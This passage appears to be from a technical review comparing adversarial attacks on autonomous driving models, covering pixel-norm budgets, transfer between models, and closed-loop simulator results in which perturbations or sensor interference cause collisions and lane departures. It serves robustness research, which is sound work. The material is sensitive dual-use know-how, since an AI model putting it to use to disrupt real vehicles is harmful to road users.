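Norms make tests easy to repeat, because two laboratories that use the same pixel scale, norm and budget allow the same set of perturbations. LPIPS scores depend on which network computes the features, and SSIM scores depend on the window size and constants. There is no standard way to measure whether a painted line looks like a skid mark.

A norm budget can also support a guarantee. Suppose an engineer could prove that a planned waypoint never moves more than one centimetre per unit of L2 change. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm of 50 could move the waypoint more than half a metre, whichever algorithm the attacker used. An attack's failure to find a harmful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists.

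Guarantees of this kind could in principle cover patches too. On the 0-to-1 scale, changing 30,000 values produces an L1 norm of at most 30,000, so a guarantee for that L1 budget would cover every patch of 100 by 100 pixels, anywhere in the image. But the same budget lets an attacker change every value in a full-size nuScenes image by about 1.8 levels, more than Zhu and colleagues needed to make BEVFormer almost useless. A guarantee limited to patches would be a more realistic goal, because it wouldn't have to cover changes across the whole image.

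Pixel attacks can expose weaknesses before anyone finds a physical way to exploit them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that altering camera images in real time is difficult, but argue that the threat still matters when an attacker knows the model and can access the running system. However, DERAIL's results on GTRS-DP showed that a planner's response to pixel attacks doesn't reliably predict its response to patches. Developers who have results for a norm budget therefore still need to test physical attacks.

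## Whether the ranking holds on unseen models and in closed-loop driving

The rankings of attacks on UniAD, ST-P3 and VAD come from white-box, open-loop tests. They could change when attacks are transferred to unseen models, or in closed-loop driving, where a car may recover from a bad plan or drift into a position that makes the next plan worse.

### Transfer between classifiers and between steering models

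Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM, the iterative form of FGSM, to make its attacks transfer better between models. On the ImageNet classifiers of 2017, MI-FGSM perturbations computed on one undefended classifier fooled others roughly twice as often as I-FGSM perturbations did. Single-step FGSM also often transferred better than I-FGSM, although I-FGSM was much stronger in white-box tests. Taking more steps under an L-infinity budget can therefore make an attack more effective against the model it was computed on but less effective against others.

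Transfer was much less successful on steering models. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested five attacks on three networks that predict a steering angle from a front-camera image. An attack counted as successful if it moved the predicted angle, scaled from −1 to 1, by more than 0.3. The first attack, iterative targeted FGSM, takes five gradient-sign steps. Opt searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm that shifts the steering by a set amount, and AdvGAN trains a second network to generate perturbations. The other two attacks are universal versions of Opt and AdvGAN, which use one perturbation for every image.

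| Attack | Average white-box success | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative targeted FGSM | 36% | not tested |
| Opt | 95% | not tested |
| Universal Opt | 99.9% | 8.7% |
| AdvGAN | 99% | 0.7% |
| Universal AdvGAN | 97% | 3.7% |

Four of the attacks had an average success rate of 98 per cent in white-box tests, but the three that Deng and colleagues transferred from one model to another averaged only 4 per cent. The highest transfer rate was 30 per cent, for universal Opt perturbations computed on a large network called VGG16 and applied to Nvidia's smaller DAVE-2. Without that case, the transfer average falls below 3 per cent.

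White-box success did not predict transfer well. AdvGAN succeeded on almost every image when it had access to the target model, but on fewer than one in a hundred when it didn't. Deng and colleagues suggest that universal Opt transferred better because it distorted the images more, so the attacks did not have equal budgets. Unequal budgets also complicate the weak white-box result for iterative FGSM, which had a perturbation setting of 0.01, while AdvGAN could change each value by up to 0.3.

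A perturbation that fails to transfer in this test may still be harmful. One that shifts the steering by 0.2 counts as a failed transfer, but the same shift on every frame could take a car out of its lane.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the attacks transferred poorly because steering models may fit the same angles with quite different functions, while classifiers trained on the same task may learn similar boundaries between classes. They didn't test this. They also left iterative FGSM out of the transfer tests because it needs gradients for each new image, although an attacker could get these from a substitute model. Their study therefore doesn't show whether momentum would help against a steering model.

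### Transfer between full driving models

Zhu and colleagues found that perturbations transferred better between 3D detectors with similar architectures, and that it made little difference whether the detectors used a bird's-eye-view grid. UniAD and VAD don't fit this pattern so neatly. Zhang and colleagues attacked each with noise computed on three kinds of model. They tried FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD in all three norms, but published only the strongest result in each case. The table gives average planning errors for the undefended targets, with the strongest of the same five attacks in the white-box test for comparison:

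| Where the attacker computed the noise | UniAD as target | VAD as target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.08 m | 0.73 m |
| A model of the same design | 1.93 m | 0.79 m |
| An adversarially trained model | 2.23 m | 1.21 m |
| The other driving model | 2.12 m | 0.76 m |
| The target itself (white-box) | 2.47 m | 1.24 m |

Noise computed on VAD added 1.04 metres to UniAD's error, three quarters of what the best white-box attack added. Noise computed on UniAD added only 0.03 metres to VAD's error. On undefended UniAD, noise from a different architecture did more damage than noise from a model of the same design, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that cross-architecture noise is the weakest kind.

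Random noise added only 0.22 metres to UniAD's error in *RobustE2E*, so UniAD isn't fragile to just any change in its images. The perturbations crafted on VAD must have exploited something the two models share, which makes it harder to explain why VAD resists perturbations crafted on UniAD. Different input sizes or pixel scales could contribute.

The choice of substitute model made a large difference on VAD. Noise from an ordinary model of the same design added 0.06 metres, while noise from an adversarially trained one added 0.48 metres, almost as much as the best white-box attack. An attacker might therefore gain more from changing the substitute than from changing the algorithm.

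Readers can't rank the norms or algorithms from these results because they don't know which of the five attacks produced each number. MI-FGSM may have been strongest in every transfer test, as the classifier results would suggest, or L2 PGD may have been strongest on VAD, as it was with white-box access. Publishing the other four results for each pair of models would make a ranking possible without new experiments.

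### How errors build up or fade

In closed loop, the effect of an attack depends on how its errors combine from frame to frame. Let y be the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose that in each frame the attack pushes the car sideways by e, and the driving model corrects a fraction k of the distance that was already there:

next y = (1 − k) · y + e

If e is 5 centimetres and k is 0.1, a constant push in one direction moves the car towards an offset of e/k, or 50 centimetres. If the push reverses every frame, the car ends up alternating between about 2.6 centimetres left and right of the centre. Planning error is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the direction of the push. An attack with a large open-loop error could therefore do less harm on the road than one with a smaller error that always pushes the same way.

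An attack can also weaken the correction. If the perturbation hides the lane lines, the model may not detect that the car has drifted. With k at 0.02 instead of 0.1, the same steady push leads to an offset of 2.5 metres.

If an attack hides a stopped lorry for half a second just as the car should brake, a correct plan in the next frame may come too late. In such cases, the damage depends more on when the error happens than on its average size.

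### Noise made in advance and noise computed for each frame

An attacker who computes new noise for each frame can use the loss gradient for the current scene. Universal noise is a single perturbation, made in advance to raise the average loss over many images. It is usually weaker on any one image, but it needs no gradients while the car is moving, and its fixed pattern may shift the plan in the same direction in successive frames.

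The ranking of norms may also differ between noise computed separately for each image and universal noise, which is the same for every image. Suppose two frames have loss gradients of (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 4), and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of 1 or the matching L1 budget of 3. With separate noise for each frame, the linear approximation gives a rise in loss of 6 under L-infinity and 12 under L1. With the same noise for both frames, the average rise is still 6 under L-infinity but falls to 7.5 under L1, because a different pixel value matters most in each frame. If the second gradient were (−4, 1, 1), universal noise would raise the loss by an average of 2 under L-infinity and 3 under L1.

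Computing time also limits the attacker. On a desktop graphics card, Deng and colleagues found that five-step iterative FGSM added 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image, Opt added 0.10 to 0.24 seconds, and the universal attacks added almost no time. A camera running at 20 frames per second delivers an image every 0.05 seconds, so even five steps against a small steering network could take too long. Many simulators can pause while the model and the attack compute, which removes this limit from the test.

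Models that use features from earlier frames may better resist patches that stay the same throughout a driving scene. Zhu and colleagues tested BEVFormer, which uses such features, and DETR3D, which doesn't. When they computed new patches for every frame, covering 5 per cent of each object's outline, BEVFormer's nuScenes detection score was 15.9, slightly below DETR3D's 16.8. When each patch had to stay the same throughout a scene, BEVFormer scored 35.0 and DETR3D 28.3. The version of BEVFormer that doesn't use earlier frames scored 30.3, which supports this explanation, although the paper doesn't give that version's score without an attack.

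### Closed-loop tests with universal noise

In *RobustE2E*, the researchers connected ST-P3 to the CARLA simulator and ran it on a short and a long route, each in three kinds of weather. They used PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.2 to make universal noise from nuScenes recordings, then added it to four simulated cameras. The noise therefore had to carry over from real photographs to computer graphics. These are the averages over the six runs:

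| Measure | No attack | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 88.2 | 29.5 |
| Route completed | 100% | 64.9% |
| Driving outside the route's lanes | 11.8% | 27.3% |
| Collisions | 0 | 1 |

CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. On one route, the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle. On another, it drove towards the far side of the road and got stuck until time ran out.

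The simulator test shows that fixed L-infinity noise can seriously disrupt driving, but not that the norm or PGD was responsible, because it included no other norm or algorithm and no random pattern of the same size. The comparison with a random pattern matters for ST-P3, because ordinary image noise raised its open-loop planning error more than any of the five image attacks did.

The researchers attacked the JetBot robot car with FGSM because a single step is fast. Besides the swerve towards the wooded area, they filmed the car leaning left during a right turn, but they gave no success rate or score. They conclude from the simulator and robot tests that driving systems amplify a model's weaknesses, since FGSM had little effect on ST-P3's plans in open loop. But JetBot uses a different and much simpler model, and the attack on it was targeted. A fair test of amplification would run the same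 model and attack in both settings.

Zhang and colleagues tested universal noise against UniAD and VAD in CARLA. They made the noise from CARLA images, but don't name the algorithm, norm or budget. The table gives each score before and after the attack:

| Measure | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 39.4 → 37.9 | 37.7 → 25.6 |
| Successful merging | 4.1% → 1.3% | 12.5% → 5.6% |
| Successful overtaking | 12.5% → 6.7% | 17.5% → 0% |
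| Successful emergency braking | 14.5% → 7.3% | 14.5% → 0% |
| Correct response to traffic signs | 18.5% → 17.6% | 25.6% → 20.0% |

UniAD's driving score fell by only 4 per cent, but its success rate at emergency braking halved. A dangerous failure can barely change the overall score, especially when the model already fails most manoeuvres without an attack.

The attack degraded VAD far more than UniAD here, the reverse of the open-loop transfer results. The difference may come from the closed loop, the switch to universal noise, the CARLA versions of the models, or chance, since the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The paper also gives inconsistent driving scores for the adversarially trained VAD under attack, with 26.87 in the text and 35.39 in the table.

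### Attacks on only some frames

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested attackers who couldn't query the driving model or see its gradients. They ran two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre CARLA route with dense traffic. Both models combine cameras with lidar, and the attacks changed only the camera images:

- **Poltergeist** simulates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture.
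- **SNAL** ("steal now, attack later") uses data collected in advance to add patterns that object detectors mistake for objects. Its L-infinity budget was 4 or 8, presumably in brightness levels.
- **ESIA** simulates electromagnetic interference that puts coloured strips across the image.

The researchers attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The simulator ran at 20 frames per second, so attacking every eleventh frame meant about two attacked frames per second. Each cell gives the driving scores for the three intervals in that order. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2.

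| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Poltergeist | 0.1 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70.0 |
| SNAL, budget 4 | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |
| SNAL, budget 8 | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 / 42.0 |
| ESIA, low | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 100 / 60.0 |
| ESIA, medium | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42.0 / 70.0 |
| ESIA, high | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100 |

Sahu and colleagues conclude that intermittent perturbations are enough to cause dangerous failures. When only every eleventh frame was attacked, the cars committed at least one infraction in 11 of the 12 tests, and neither model committed any without an attack. The overall pattern is convincing, but the individual scores are not, because each seems to come from a single run and one collision with a vehicle reduces a perfect score to 60. Without an attack, Interfuser also drove so cautiously that it ran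 out of time, and it scored lower than it did in three of the attacked runs.

When Poltergeist blurred every frame, Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.23 to 1.47 metres. When it blurred only every fourth or eleventh frame, the distance was no greater than without an attack, but the car had three and two collisions respectively. The model apparently corrected its drift between attacked frames but couldn't undo its mistakes around other road users. A measure of average path error could easily miss this kind of failure.

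Doubling SNAL's L-infinity budget lowered the driving score in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in two and raised it in one. With only one run per setting, chance could explain the increase, and we can't tell from these tests how damage depends on the budget.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector that compares overlapping camera views and consecutive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, including those with SNAL's small perturbations, but it had trained on the same three attacks, and the attackers did not try to evade it. A method that looked only for unusual images caught the blur but missed SNAL, so a small norm may help an attacker escape general checks without fooling a detector trained on that attack.

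### What a closed-loop comparison of the norms would need

None of these studies compared L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks in closed loop. The *RobustE2E* test used one L-infinity attack, Zhang and colleagues don't name theirs, and Sahu and colleagues limited only SNAL by a norm. When they tested Adversarial Flow Matching, Zeng and colleagues compared FGSM with PGD on simulated routes but gave no pixel budget for either. Sahu and colleagues also describe *Adversarial Driving* (2023), in which Wu, Yunas and colleagues attacked a simple camera-only model at every time step. Those attacks pushed the car out of its lane more effectively than random noise, but the simulated roads had no traffic.

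A useful experiment would attack one driving model under all three norms with matched budgets, running each search until it stops improving. For each norm, it would use a tracking loss and a planning loss, and test each loss with both universal noise and noise computed for each frame, making 12 attacks. Random noise in each norm and a run without any attack would bring the total to 16 conditions.

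If a car collides on 20 per cent of runs under one attack and 40 per cent under another, researchers would need about 80 independent runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. All 16 conditions would then take 1,280 runs. Researchers should report collisions, lane departures and route completion separately.

The following results would help to decide between the four explanations:

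| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step L-infinity attacks are the most dangerous | They cause the most crashes with either loss, even after the L1 and L2 searches have finished | L1 or L2 attacks with matched budgets cause as many crashes |
| L1 and L2 attacks looked weak because of poor searches | Replacing the old searches with better ones closes most of the gap in crashes | The gap remains although the L1 and L2 attacks reach an equal or higher loss |
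| The objective matters more than the norm | Changing from the tracking loss to the planning loss affects driving more than changing the norm | Changing the norm has the larger effect with both losses |
| Pixel norms are a poor measure of danger | Models that resist pixel attacks still fail with printed patches or blurred cameras | Results at a given pixel budget reliably predict which models fail under physical attacks |

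More than one explanation could be right. For example, better searches might strengthen L1 attacks considerably, and the choice of loss might still matter more than the norm. Testing the last explanation would also require several driving models and a set of physical attacks, which the 16 conditions don't include.

To test transfer, researchers could run the same attacks on a second model and apply the resulting perturbations to the first. They should include MI-FGSM and PGD with the same L-infinity budget, starting point and step size. If MI-FGSM caused more crashes than PGD only in transfer, that would support Dong and colleagues' original reason for using momentum. If the ranking changed with each pair of models, no single algorithm would be the right choice for testing a car against an attacker who lacks its model's gradients.
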